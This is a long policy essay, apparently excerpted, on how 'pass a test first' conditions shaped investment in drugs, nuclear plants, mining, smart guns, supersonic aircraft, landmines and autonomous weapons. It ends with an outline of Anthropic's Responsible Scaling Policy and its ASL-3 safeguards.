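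About 179,000 patients gained a total of 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each. Only 45 percent of patients received a drug that extended survival in its approved use, and 17 percent received one for a use that the company or the FDA later withdrew. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the years gained. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. That cost ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

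So the reply is right on average, but a few groups gained a great deal, while more than half of patients got an expensive drug with no proven effect on how long they would live. The study left out quality of life, which could change the result in either direction.

It also took the list of drugs as given. If Budish and colleagues are right that shorter trials attract research, some of the 90 uses would never have reached patients under a stricter criterion, rather than reaching them later. But a company that can sell a drug because it shrinks tumors has less reason to look for one that extends life. Nobody has measured how these two effects compare.

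### Making companies finish the second trial

A company earns nothing from a new drug until the drug passes a trial, but once it has accelerated approval, the company is already selling it and can lose those sales if the confirmatory trial fails. A company that privately doubts its drug therefore does best if the confirmatory trial never ends. In the spending model, a company gains little by passing the second test if it loses nothing by not taking it.

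The timing of the trials fits the suspicion that companies stall. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that trials showing a large clinical benefit took a median of 2.3 years to complete, compared with 3.9 years for the rest. Companies may move faster when they expect good results. But a powerful drug also produces a clear result sooner, so the difference doesn't prove that companies stalled.

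The FDA could be slow to act even after a trial had finished. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023 while its maker contested the withdrawal.

Withdrawals of cancer drugs had already become faster. Liu and colleagues found that, for approvals between 2013 and 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, but the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

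In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This matters because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug from their own doctor. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally count a trial as under way only if it had begun enrolling patients and had a realistic completion date. The 2022 law also requires companies to report on their trials' progress every six months, and it simplified the process for withdrawing approval. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the simpler process would let the agency act more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024).

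Since then, the FDA has also loosened its demands. In September 2025, it announced that it could approve some drugs for very rare genetic diseases based on a single trial with supporting evidence, such as proof that the drug corrects the underlying defect. In February 2026, the agency's leaders wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that one main trial plus supporting evidence would become the default for new drugs generally. The FDA had traditionally expected two main trials, although since 1997 Congress had allowed it to accept one, and it often did.

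By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. The FDA's leaders argued that researchers now know enough about how drugs work for other evidence to replace the second trial. If that evidence is weak, the FDA will approve more drugs that don't work.

Dropping a trial also saves money and often time, so the device and cancer studies both suggest companies will start more projects. The increase should be largest among small companies and for diseases where each trial takes years. It will take several years to see whether this happens, and longer to learn how many of the new drugs work.

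## When a condition stops or deters development

A drug company can run the trial it needs to sell its drug, but a utility that wants to build a nuclear plant in California has to wait for the federal government. Since 1976, state law has banned new plants, with a few exempted, until someone demonstrates a permanent way to dispose of highly radioactive waste and the responsible federal agency approves it. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), neither the state's Energy Commission nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ever found that such a technology exists.

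### A condition that only Washington could meet

Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. In the 1970s, utilities kept it in pools of water beside the reactors. They had designed the pools for short-term storage because they expected someone to reprocess the fuel, but nobody did, and the pools were filling up. A reactor with nowhere to put its spent fuel would have to shut down.

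Utilities could not solve this problem themselves. Congress had made the Department of Energy responsible for permanent disposal, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided what was safe. Even if both agencies acted, California's legislature could overturn the state's finding that they had met the condition. Spending more barely improved a utility's chance of passing, so it made sense to spend almost nothing on passing, even if a permit was worth billions.

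According to the Online Archive of California, most utilities had supported the law anyway because voters were about to decide on a stricter measure, Proposition 15. Voters rejected the measure, but the compromise law still applied to the utilities.

The condition soon affected San Diego Gas & Electric, which had been planning the Sundesert nuclear plant near Blythe since 1972 and had already bought the land. The company asked the legislature for an exemption. In January 1978 the state Senate voted 21 to 10 in favor, but an Assembly committee refused, which ended the project, according to San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*. The company withdrew its federal application in 1980.

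Two other utilities challenged the law in court. Planning a new plant took 12 to 14 years, and one of the two, Pacific Gas & Electric, had spent at least $10 million before it filed its first notice with the state. A district court found that the law made further investment "an unreasonable risk", and that the companies would revive their plans if the law were struck down.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld California's law. States may not regulate nuclear safety, but they may decide whether a plant makes economic sense. The Court accepted the state's explanation that it was worried about cost, since nobody could estimate the price of disposal until the federal government had chosen a method. The same reasoning made it hard for California to offer utilities an easier test, because federal law would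 have overridden a state safety standard for waste that a utility could meet.

Congress tried to advance nuclear waste disposal with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The Senate adopted an amendment declaring that the Act itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The amendment would have helped utilities pass California's test even though no spent fuel had been buried, but the final Act left it out. The government was supposed to start accepting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but technical problems, lawsuits and rising costs stalled the project.

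The law was probably not the only reason California built so little. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s even in states without such laws, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The companies also promised to revive their plans during a lawsuit, when they had a strong incentive to say so. Sundesert is the clearest case of the condition ending a project.

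The condition also discouraged design much less than construction. Many of the companies now developing new kinds of reactor are based in California, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). They can't build their reactors there, but they can hope to sell them elsewhere.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reports that fourteen states adopted some restriction on new reactors and that almost half have removed theirs in the past decade. It lists rising electricity demand and climate goals among the reasons. New Jersey's 1973 law also made approval of new reactors depend on a federally approved way to dispose of waste. The governor's office called this "an outdated standard that cannot be met", according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. The law that replaced the 1973 law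 in 2026 lets the state approve a plant that stores its waste safely under federal rules, a condition the plant's owner can meet.

California has been more cautious. A bill that became law on September 30, 2026, orders a study of new nuclear plants by January 2028 but leaves the condition in place (CalMatters, *AB 2647*, 2026). It also allows state agencies to evaluate nuclear power. According to the bill's author, the agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 modeling of a carbon-free grid because of the moratorium, so the condition had discouraged even research into whether to keep the moratorium.

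### "Prove it first"

Copper, zinc and gold often occur in sulfide ores, which can produce sulfuric acid when mining exposes them to air and water. The acid dissolves metals and carries them into streams and wells. A Wisconsin law (Wisconsin Legislature, 1998) barred the state from permitting a new sulfide mine until the applicant showed that one such mine in the United States or Canada, in rock likely to produce acid, had operated for at least ten years without polluting water through acid drainage or heavy metals, and that one had been closed for at least ten years without doing so.

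The law passed 29 to 3 in one chamber and 91 to 6 in the other, according to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported it. The group complains that the state's Department of Natural Resources then weakened the law by letting applicants use a different mine for each requirement.

Unlike California's utilities, mining companies had some control over the condition, because they run mines. But even a clean mine that opened on the day the law took effect in April 1998, closed after exactly ten years, and was monitored for another ten could not have met both requirements before April 2018. Legislators voted to repeal the law in November 2017.

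Waiting 20 years makes passing worth much less. If a company discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, $100 million in 20 years is worth about $15 million today. A company that ran a clean mine would also have had to share the benefit. The law did not specify whose mine had to be clean, so one good example could have helped every company that wanted to mine in Wisconsin. A better design for the proposed mine would not have helped meet the condition, which depended on the record of mines that already existed.

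Companies therefore looked for an existing example. According to Climate Solutions Law, supporters of repeal pointed to Flambeau, a copper and gold mine near Ladysmith, Wisconsin. Flambeau operated only from about 1993 to 1997, so it could not have met the ten-year operating requirement. It might have met the other requirement, but monitoring had found elevated copper at the site. The Sierra Club quotes the geochemist Robert Moran as saying he knew of no metal-sulfide mine in the world that met the criteria.

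Thomas Evans, a state geologist, said of the rule to the newspaper Isthmus, "Boy, do the companies hate that." The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty (2021), a conservative law group, argued that companies had no guarantee that any example would qualify. Tom Tiffany, the state senator behind the repeal, argued in *How Wisconsin can help America make things again* (2017) that the state could already judge each proposed mine on its merits.

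Tiffany's argument has some force, because a permit review examines the proposed mine, and a well-designed mine should not be rejected because others leaked. But a review before construction relies on predictions about how rock and water will behave for decades, and the 1998 law required evidence that such predictions had come true at least once. If no company could find a clean mine after 19 years of looking, that was useful information about the risk. Norton (2017), in *Wisconsin and the Dangers of Sulfide-ore Copper Mining*, saw the repeal as a tacit admission that all such mines pollute.

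That goes too far, because the industry may have failed for other reasons. It had little to gain from commissioning long studies of closed mines for one state, and a strict reading of "without pollution" could disqualify a mine for a small leak. The lack of new mines also doesn't show how many the law prevented. The best-known project of the time, the Crandon mine, ended in 2003 when two Native American tribes bought the site.

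### The first smart gun in the shop

The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* (2002) aimed at "fostering the development of personalized handguns" by threatening to restrict sales of other handguns. Personalized handguns, or smart guns, fire only for an authorized user. Supporters hoped they would prevent accidents, suicides and the resale of guns on the black market.

Once a manufacturer had delivered a production model to a dealer anywhere in the United States, and New Jersey's attorney general had confirmed that it qualified, dealers in New Jersey would have had about three years to stop selling any other type of handgun, except to the police. Unlike the earlier rules, this one would have banned competing handguns, and only after a product passed.

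In theory the reward was generous, because the first company with a good smart gun would have had a whole state's customers. But the company first needed a shop to sell the gun, and a shop in another state would get none of that reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dealer in Maryland expected to earn $5,000 a year from the new pistol and $200,000 from everything else. If 3 percent of its other business left in protest, it would lose $6,000, more than it earned from the pistol.

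In 2014 the German company Armatix was trying to sell the iP1, a pistol that works only near a matching wristwatch. A California gun club that had displayed it faced furious customers and denied ever selling it. A Maryland shop, Engage Armament, announced that it would stock the pistol but quickly backed out after its owner received death threats. Many of the objectors feared that a single sale would start the countdown in New Jersey's law. By June the gun was on sale in Europe but not in American shops. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) attributed this partly to the law.

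The countdown would not have started anyway. According to NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, the attorney general decided later that year that the iP1 did not qualify because anyone could fire it while the watch was in range. By then, dealers had seen what happened to a shop that agreed to sell one.

Some of the law's supporters came to think it had backfired. Loretta Weinberg, a Democratic state senator, offered in 2014 to repeal it if gun groups stopped opposing smart guns. New Jersey Democrats later said the law had stifled development and delayed sales, according to The Truth About Guns, a website for gun owners. In WHYY's *A Jersey mystery*, a campaigner named Miller accepts part of the blame for backing the compromise that delayed the mandate until smart guns were on sale.

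New Jersey replaced the law in 2019. A commission now decides which smart guns meet its standards, and once it approves one, each dealer has to offer at least one approved model. A dealer that repeatedly refuses can lose its license for six months, according to *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a guide from the gun-control group Giffords. Ordinary handguns stay on sale, so their owners have much less reason to attack the first shop that sells smart guns.

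The evidence that the old law delayed sales of the iP1 is fairly good. People on both sides described the same mechanism, and the protests came when a sale seemed close. It is harder to show that the law delayed the technology itself. Gun owners had boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000, two years before the law, after the company signed an agreement with the Clinton administration that included work on smart guns. The iP1 was also expensive and fired only .22-caliber rounds, which many people consider too weak for self-defense.

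In 2023, after the 2019 repeal, the Colorado company Biofire began taking orders for a pistol that recognizes its owner's fingerprint or face. The repeal may have made investors and dealers more comfortable, but sensors had also improved a lot since 2014, so the timing doesn't establish whether the law had deterred development.

### A speed limit for a noise problem

The United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land since 1973. An aircraft at that speed creates shock waves that reach the ground as a sonic boom. Test flights in the 1960s and 1970s had led to a public backlash. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's 2026 proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, the agency chose a speed limit because it could not reliably monitor or control booms and researchers could not identify a boom level that people would accept.

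The speed limit applied even if no boom reached the ground. A company could get special permission for test flights in a restricted area, but making a plane quieter would not qualify it to carry passengers above the limit. For airlines, this was a categorical ban on high speed, which served as a proxy for noise.

Critics can argue that banning supersonic flight over land regardless of noise removes the reason to build a quiet aircraft. A manufacturer might have to accept a longer nose, less cabin space or a lower speed to reduce the boom, but it would gain no extra routes if quiet and loud aircraft could both fly supersonically only over the sea. The FAA now accepts part of this argument. It says the ban restricts aircraft even when they can avoid the harm the ban was meant to prevent, and it expects clearer rules to encourage new designs.

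But some people did work on quiet aircraft under the ban. Much of this work was publicly funded, like the long cancer trials that companies avoided. NASA built the X-59, an aircraft shaped to soften the boom. The company Boom Supersonic also invested private money while the ban was in force. On February 10, 2025, four months before President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, it broke the sound barrier in a test aircraft without a boom reaching the ground.

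It may have expected the ban to end. The FAA had said in 1973 that boomless flight might one day be possible, and in 2018 Congress told the agency to develop policies for supersonic aircraft. Fuel and development costs would also have discouraged manufacturers under any noise rule. Airlines could always fly supersonic over the ocean, yet no supersonic airliner has replaced Concorde since it retired in 2003.

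The FAA's proposal, published on July 2, 2026, would let an operator fly faster than sound over land if it showed, by measurement, modeling or another approved method, that the pressure from its booms at the surface would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. The operator would no longer need permission for each flight or area. Aerospace America points out that the limit is on pressure, not decibels or human annoyance. The new criterion is therefore still a proxy, although a much closer one than speed.

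The FAA's proposal still favors one way of keeping supersonic flight quiet. Boom's test flight used Mach cutoff, in which the aircraft flies high and only a little faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the shock waves back upward before they reach the ground. This works only in suitable weather and at speeds up to about 1.3 times that of sound. The FAA based its limit partly on NASA's measurements of this technique. The X-59 instead lets a softer boom reach the ground, and the FAA says its proposal would not permit such flights if they exceeded the limit. The proposal therefore makes no allowance for a company that can reshape an aircraft to make only a gentle thump at higher speed. The FAA says that approach needs more research, and an international standard for it is not due until 2031.

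The rule is still a proposal. Public comments closed on August 17, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026), and a parallel bill is before Congress. The FAA planned a second proposal for later in 2026 and still has to set noise limits for takeoff and landing. The president's order requires final noise standards by June 6, 2027. The FAA does not expect manufacturers to apply for certification based on the first rule alone.

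### Why money did not go into passing

The table compares these four rules with the American exhaust limits, which did lead companies to invest in passing.

| Rule | Who could satisfy it | How soon | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits, 1970 | Carmakers and their suppliers | About 5 to 10 years | Carmakers that fell behind |
| Supersonic ban, 1973 | Nobody | Never | Nobody, as there was no test to pass |
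| California nuclear law, 1976 | The federal government | Not in 50 years | People near the disposal site |
| Wisconsin mining law, 1998 | Mine operators in the US and Canada | 10 to 20 years for a new mine | People near the new mines |
| New Jersey handgun law, 2002 | Gunmakers | Possibly within a few years | Buyers and sellers of ordinary handguns |

A larger reward for passing can revive investment when a test is merely hard, but not when the firm can't control the result. Rising demand for electricity has made reactor permits more valuable, but a utility in California still can't approve a waste site. The higher value instead gives the utility a reason to pay for lobbyists or build in another state.

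A condition within a firm's control can still deter development if it would take too long to meet. Wisconsin could have shortened the wait by accepting monitored stages, such as permitting a small mine after a working mine had run for three years without polluting. That would have given companies a nearer goal but put the water at greater risk. An AI company that promises safeguards nobody yet knows how to build may face a similar problem.

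Almost every condition hurts someone, so its effect also depends on whether the people it hurts can stop the first firm that passes. Engelhard lost Chrysler's business over its catalytic converter, but it still had Ford, and the regulators had already heard its evidence. Armatix could reach buyers only through dealers whose other customers would lose if it succeeded. The people of Nevada, who would have had to live near California's nuclear waste, had senators and lawyers to help them oppose it.

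A law that deters development can still give its supporters what they want. Many supporters of the California and Wisconsin laws were content to have no new reactors or mines, and the laws spared both states some of the waste and pollution those supporters feared. Some of the harm may have moved to places that burned more gas or mined the copper instead. The New Jersey handgun law can't be defended this way, because its stated purpose was to get smart guns developed, and in 16 years it never took effect.

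## Whether a condition makes a weapon acceptable: landmines and autonomous weapons

Gun owners opposed New Jersey's law because one approved smart gun could have ended sales of ordinary handguns. Campaigners against weapons of war worry instead that approval makes a weapon respectable. If a rule lists the features of an acceptable mine, a defense ministry can buy that mine openly, and its maker and the soldiers trained to use it then have a reason to keep it legal. A categorical ban leaves no approved mine to buy, and may stigmatize the weapon even in countries that never sign. Governments wrote both kinds of landmine rule within two years.

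### A test in 1996 and a ban in 1997

In May 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, amended its protocol on mines to set a test for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. These mines must have a self-destruct mechanism and a backup, typically a battery that runs down. The self-destruct mechanism must blow up at least 90 percent of activated mines within 30 days, and the backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

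If exactly 10 percent of the mines fail to blow up, the backup has to disable 99 of every 100 that remain. A field of 1,000 mines would then hold 100 unexploded ones, one of which still worked. A farmer can't tell which one works, so the field is unusable until a clearance team has dealt with all 100.

Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard, unless the army marks, fences and monitors the minefield. An army can therefore keep using mines that last for decades if it keeps civilians out. Countries unable to comply at once could put off the requirement for nine years.

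Many campaigners and some governments thought this was far too weak, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member could block something stronger. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they produced the 1997 Ottawa treaty. It bans the countries that join from using, developing, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, whether or not the mines destroy themselves. The treaty defines these as mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so it does not ban anti-vehicle mines or charges that a soldier sets off remotely.

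According to Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by anti-mine campaigners, more than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines and about 40 of them have stopped. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. Clearance work and the end of several older wars contributed to the fall, along with the treaty.

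The 1996 test had no visible effect on that scale. The United States already owned self-destructing mines, so the test, like the cluster munition treaty's exemption, suited existing products. Many potential buyers of compliant mines then joined the Ottawa treaty, and this removed much of the market before anyone could have developed a new design. Because the two rules overlapped so soon, nobody can know how much research the test alone would have prompted.

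There are some signs of this effect in countries that have not joined the Ottawa treaty. China has reported destroying hundreds of thousands of older mines that did not comply. Russia developed the POM-3, a scatterable mine that senses footsteps and destroys itself after a set time, and has used it in Ukraine alongside old mines that stay live indefinitely. But a timer also helps an army that wants to advance over the same ground later, so Russia may have wanted one anyway.

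### Mines with a timer

American self-destructing mines blow up after a preset time of between four hours and 15 days. The Defense Department said the mechanism failed about once in 10,000 times. US forces used about 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, nearly all of this type, so about 12 should have been left unexploded. But the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found nearly 2,000 in one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors. That makes the failure rate at least 1.7 percent, more than 150 times the official figure. The true rate could still be within the protocol's 10 percent limit, and most of the mines left behind had probably stopped working when their batteries died.

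Self-destructing mines had defenders in Washington for decades. In 2004 the Bush administration decided to give up long-lasting mines but keep self-destructing ones. Obama barred the use of those too in 2014, except in Korea. Trump allowed them again in 2020, and in 2022 Biden gave them up almost everywhere for US forces. In November 2024, Biden nevertheless approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine, which belongs to the Ottawa treaty. Officials defended the decision by pointing out that the mines need battery power and become inert within weeks, the feature that had satisfied the 1996 test. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a reversal of Biden's 2022 policy.

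The treaty banning anti-personnel mines may have affected the United States too, although it never joined. Its forces have used almost no such mines since 1991, and its factories stopped making them in 1997. But Congress halted exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so at least some of the stigma came from the campaign against mines and not from the ban.

American research also moved toward weapons outside the Ottawa definition. The Army developed Spider, a set of small grenade launchers with tripwires. When someone trips a wire, Spider alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. The Army had planned an override that would have let Spider fire without that decision, but dropped the override after critics objected.

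The XM204 is a hand-placed mine that attacks only vehicles. When it detects one nearby, it launches a munition that strikes from above. The Army began looking for such weapons after Obama's 2014 policy, because its older scatterable systems mixed anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines. In 2023 it awarded a production contract worth about $354 million to Textron, the former maker of the CBU-105. So a near-total ban on using anti-personnel mines led to investment in anti-vehicle mines, much as the cluster munition treaty encouraged an Israeli company to offer a shell with a single warhead.

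### Five countries leave the ban

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and a country at war cannot leave until the war ends. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they plan to produce mines at home.

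All five countries that left remain bound by the 1996 protocol. It still lets them lay long-lasting mines along their borders if they fence and monitor the minefields, so it will give them a reason to choose self-destructing mines only where they want to scatter mines or can't guard the minefield.

These withdrawals suggest that stigma restrains governments best while they see little use for the weapon. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. Most members have stayed, but most of those do not border Russia.

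### Should autonomous weapons have to pass a test?

An anti-personnel mine kills without a soldier deciding to kill that particular person. Autonomous weapons do the same with sensors and software, and they can also search for targets. In September 2026, a UN expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. The description covers weapons and technological components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari analyzes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

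Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case for banning autonomous weapons only until they meet a condition. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can hold its fire when unsure of a target because it does not need to protect itself. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. He later supported a moratorium until autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, but opposed a permanent ban because it might lead to more civilian deaths.

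*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, calls instead for a ban on development, production and use. It argues that machines would lack the judgment and compassion needed to protect civilians. The two organizations have also argued against waiting to see whether the technology can comply with the law, because governments that have paid for a weapon and planned around it will be reluctant to give it up. Even if one army builds a lawful version, others can copy the hardware and leave out the restraints.

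Arkin's argument depends partly on what armies would otherwise use. A careful machine could save lives if it replaces a frightened 19-year-old with a rifle, but it would have to perform much better to improve on a remotely piloted drone whose operator can watch a house for hours. The opponents' argument depends on whether a ban would stop development. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives both armies a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, whatever a treaty requires.

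Since 2012, a Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, has allowed many autonomous weapons only if senior officials approve them before development and again before use, with realistic testing in between. As with the cluster munition policy, the department that wanted the weapons decided whether they passed. The directive did not stop the Pentagon from investing heavily in autonomous drones.

### When passing makes the weapon better

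The laws of war require a weapon's user to distinguish fighters from civilians, an ability that armies would pay for anyway.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon searches a district containing 20 fighters and 980 civilians, and classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It would attack about 20 fighters and 10 civilians. With 99.9 percent accuracy, it would still attack about 20 fighters but only one civilian. The improvement that cuts civilian deaths by 90 percent also makes commanders trust the weapon more. If they then use it in a city where the 20 fighters are among 20,000 civilians, it would attack 20 civilians, twice as many as the less accurate weapon attacked in the first district. Opponents of these weapons therefore have good reason to distrust a moratorium that ends when the weapons pass a test.

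The law also imposes duties that help the attacker less. A weapon must not attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and its user must judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Without a legal obligation, an army would have little reason to pay a company to teach a drone to recognize surrender. A condition based on these duties would change research more than one based on target recognition, but would also be harder to test.

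### Which weapons governments will give up

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), law professor Sean Watts looked for patterns in past attempts to restrict weapons. He identified six traits that affect how easily a weapon can be regulated: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat its wounds in the usual ways, how far it disrupts the existing military or social order, and how notorious it is. Effective, widely deployed weapons with familiar wounds tend to resist regulation. Notorious or disruptive ones are easier to regulate, partly because powerful states fear that disruptive weapons would weaken their position. Novelty has made some weapons easier to regulate and others harder.

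Blinding lasers fit the tolerant pattern. In 1995, CCW members banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had widely deployed them. The injury was horrifying, doctors could not repair it, and armies could manage without the weapons. Anti-personnel mines were harder to ban because many armies owned them, but photographs of children with missing legs had made them notorious.

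Autonomous weapons are new and notorious, but they are also effective, and armies are deploying more of them. If Watts is right, they should become harder to restrict with each year of use, which supports Human Rights Watch's case for acting early. A performance test could also make them harder to restrict, because a weapon that passes is probably more useful to its army than the one that failed. Mines that passed their test were safer than the ones that failed, but not much more powerful.

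Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, ask whether states want a limit on a weapon and whether that limit is workable. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilizing they think it is. To be workable, a limit must be clear, and states must be able to verify or otherwise trust each other's compliance. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple, complete bans have tended to hold better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. For example, restrictions on how submarines could attack merchant ships collapsed in both world wars.

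The Ottawa treaty has changed more than the 1996 protocol, despite defections, partly because violations are easier to identify. An observer who finds a member's anti-personnel mine has found a violation, whereas checking compliance with the protocol requires knowing how thousands of mines behave after 30 and 120 days. Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than either treaty, because the only difference between a drone that waits for a human's approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting. Inspectors could look for weapons designed to attack people, but the same drone can often attack both people and trucks.

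### By type or by performance?

The CCW's expert group has spent years on a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), bans weapons mainly based on how they perform. It forbids the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, and of any whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, as existing law does, and advises states to restrict the weapons' targets to military objects. But it does not ban any type of autonomous weapon that an army could use lawfully.

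Unlike the mines protocol, the draft also sets no failure rates. Under the draft, states should test their own weapons, review them for legality and, if they wish, compare practices with other states. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" without defining how much is enough. Its suggested safeguards include timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism, but with no required success rate. Developers therefore have no definite target to invest in meeting, and an army can declare that its own weapon complies.

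The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July 2026 version as a basis for negotiating a treaty but asked for two limits by type. One would forbid developing or using autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same words that define a mine in the Ottawa treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. The other limit, which appeared in earlier drafts, would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would rule out targets such as a bus that soldiers have borrowed, which is a legal target but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

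Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. On September 3, 2026, a day before the group adopted its report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, announced that he had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Without a provision on manufacturing, the rules apply mainly to the army that uses an unlawful weapon, and a company can keep developing one in the hope that it will eventually comply.

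The agreed description of the weapons uses the phrase "operating together" for their components, where earlier drafts used "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the new wording could extend to sensors and software that merely might feed information to a weapon. But the description excludes a weapon if a human operator intervenes, which could create another way around a future rule. A manufacturer might add a person who approves targets faster than anyone could check them, and what companies build will depend heavily on whether that counts as intervention.

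### Two more years of talks

In September, Austria complained of last-minute changes and deletions but wanted to use the agreed text to negotiate a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress made. Russia opposed new restrictions, arguing that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. Russia's argument resembles Arkin's but leaves out the moratorium.

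Before the November review conference, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

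The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. All 128 CCW members must agree on the result.

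Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should be ready to consider negotiating a treaty outside the UN framework. Supporters of the landmine ban took that route after the 1996 protocol disappointed them. Such a treaty could include the ban on certain types of weapon that the Red Cross wants, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join it.

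## AI companies' if-then commitments

An AI company that sets conditions for itself can't bind its rivals, just as a treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind countries that stayed out of it. Anthropic set such conditions in September 2023 in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Each company writes its own criteria and decides whether it has met them, as the Pentagon did with cluster munitions.

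### From test to release

In the second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company committed itself not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This involved four steps:

1. Anthropic ran a full set of tests whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements.
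2. Staff had to argue that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic technical education who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon.
3. If they couldn't make that argument, the company had to put stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic called the safeguards for this threshold ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3.
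4. The company could release the model once it judged that the safeguards met the standard.

ASL-3 has two sets of safeguards, one for deployment and one for security. For deployment, separate AI models called classifiers read users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous ones. The security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights.

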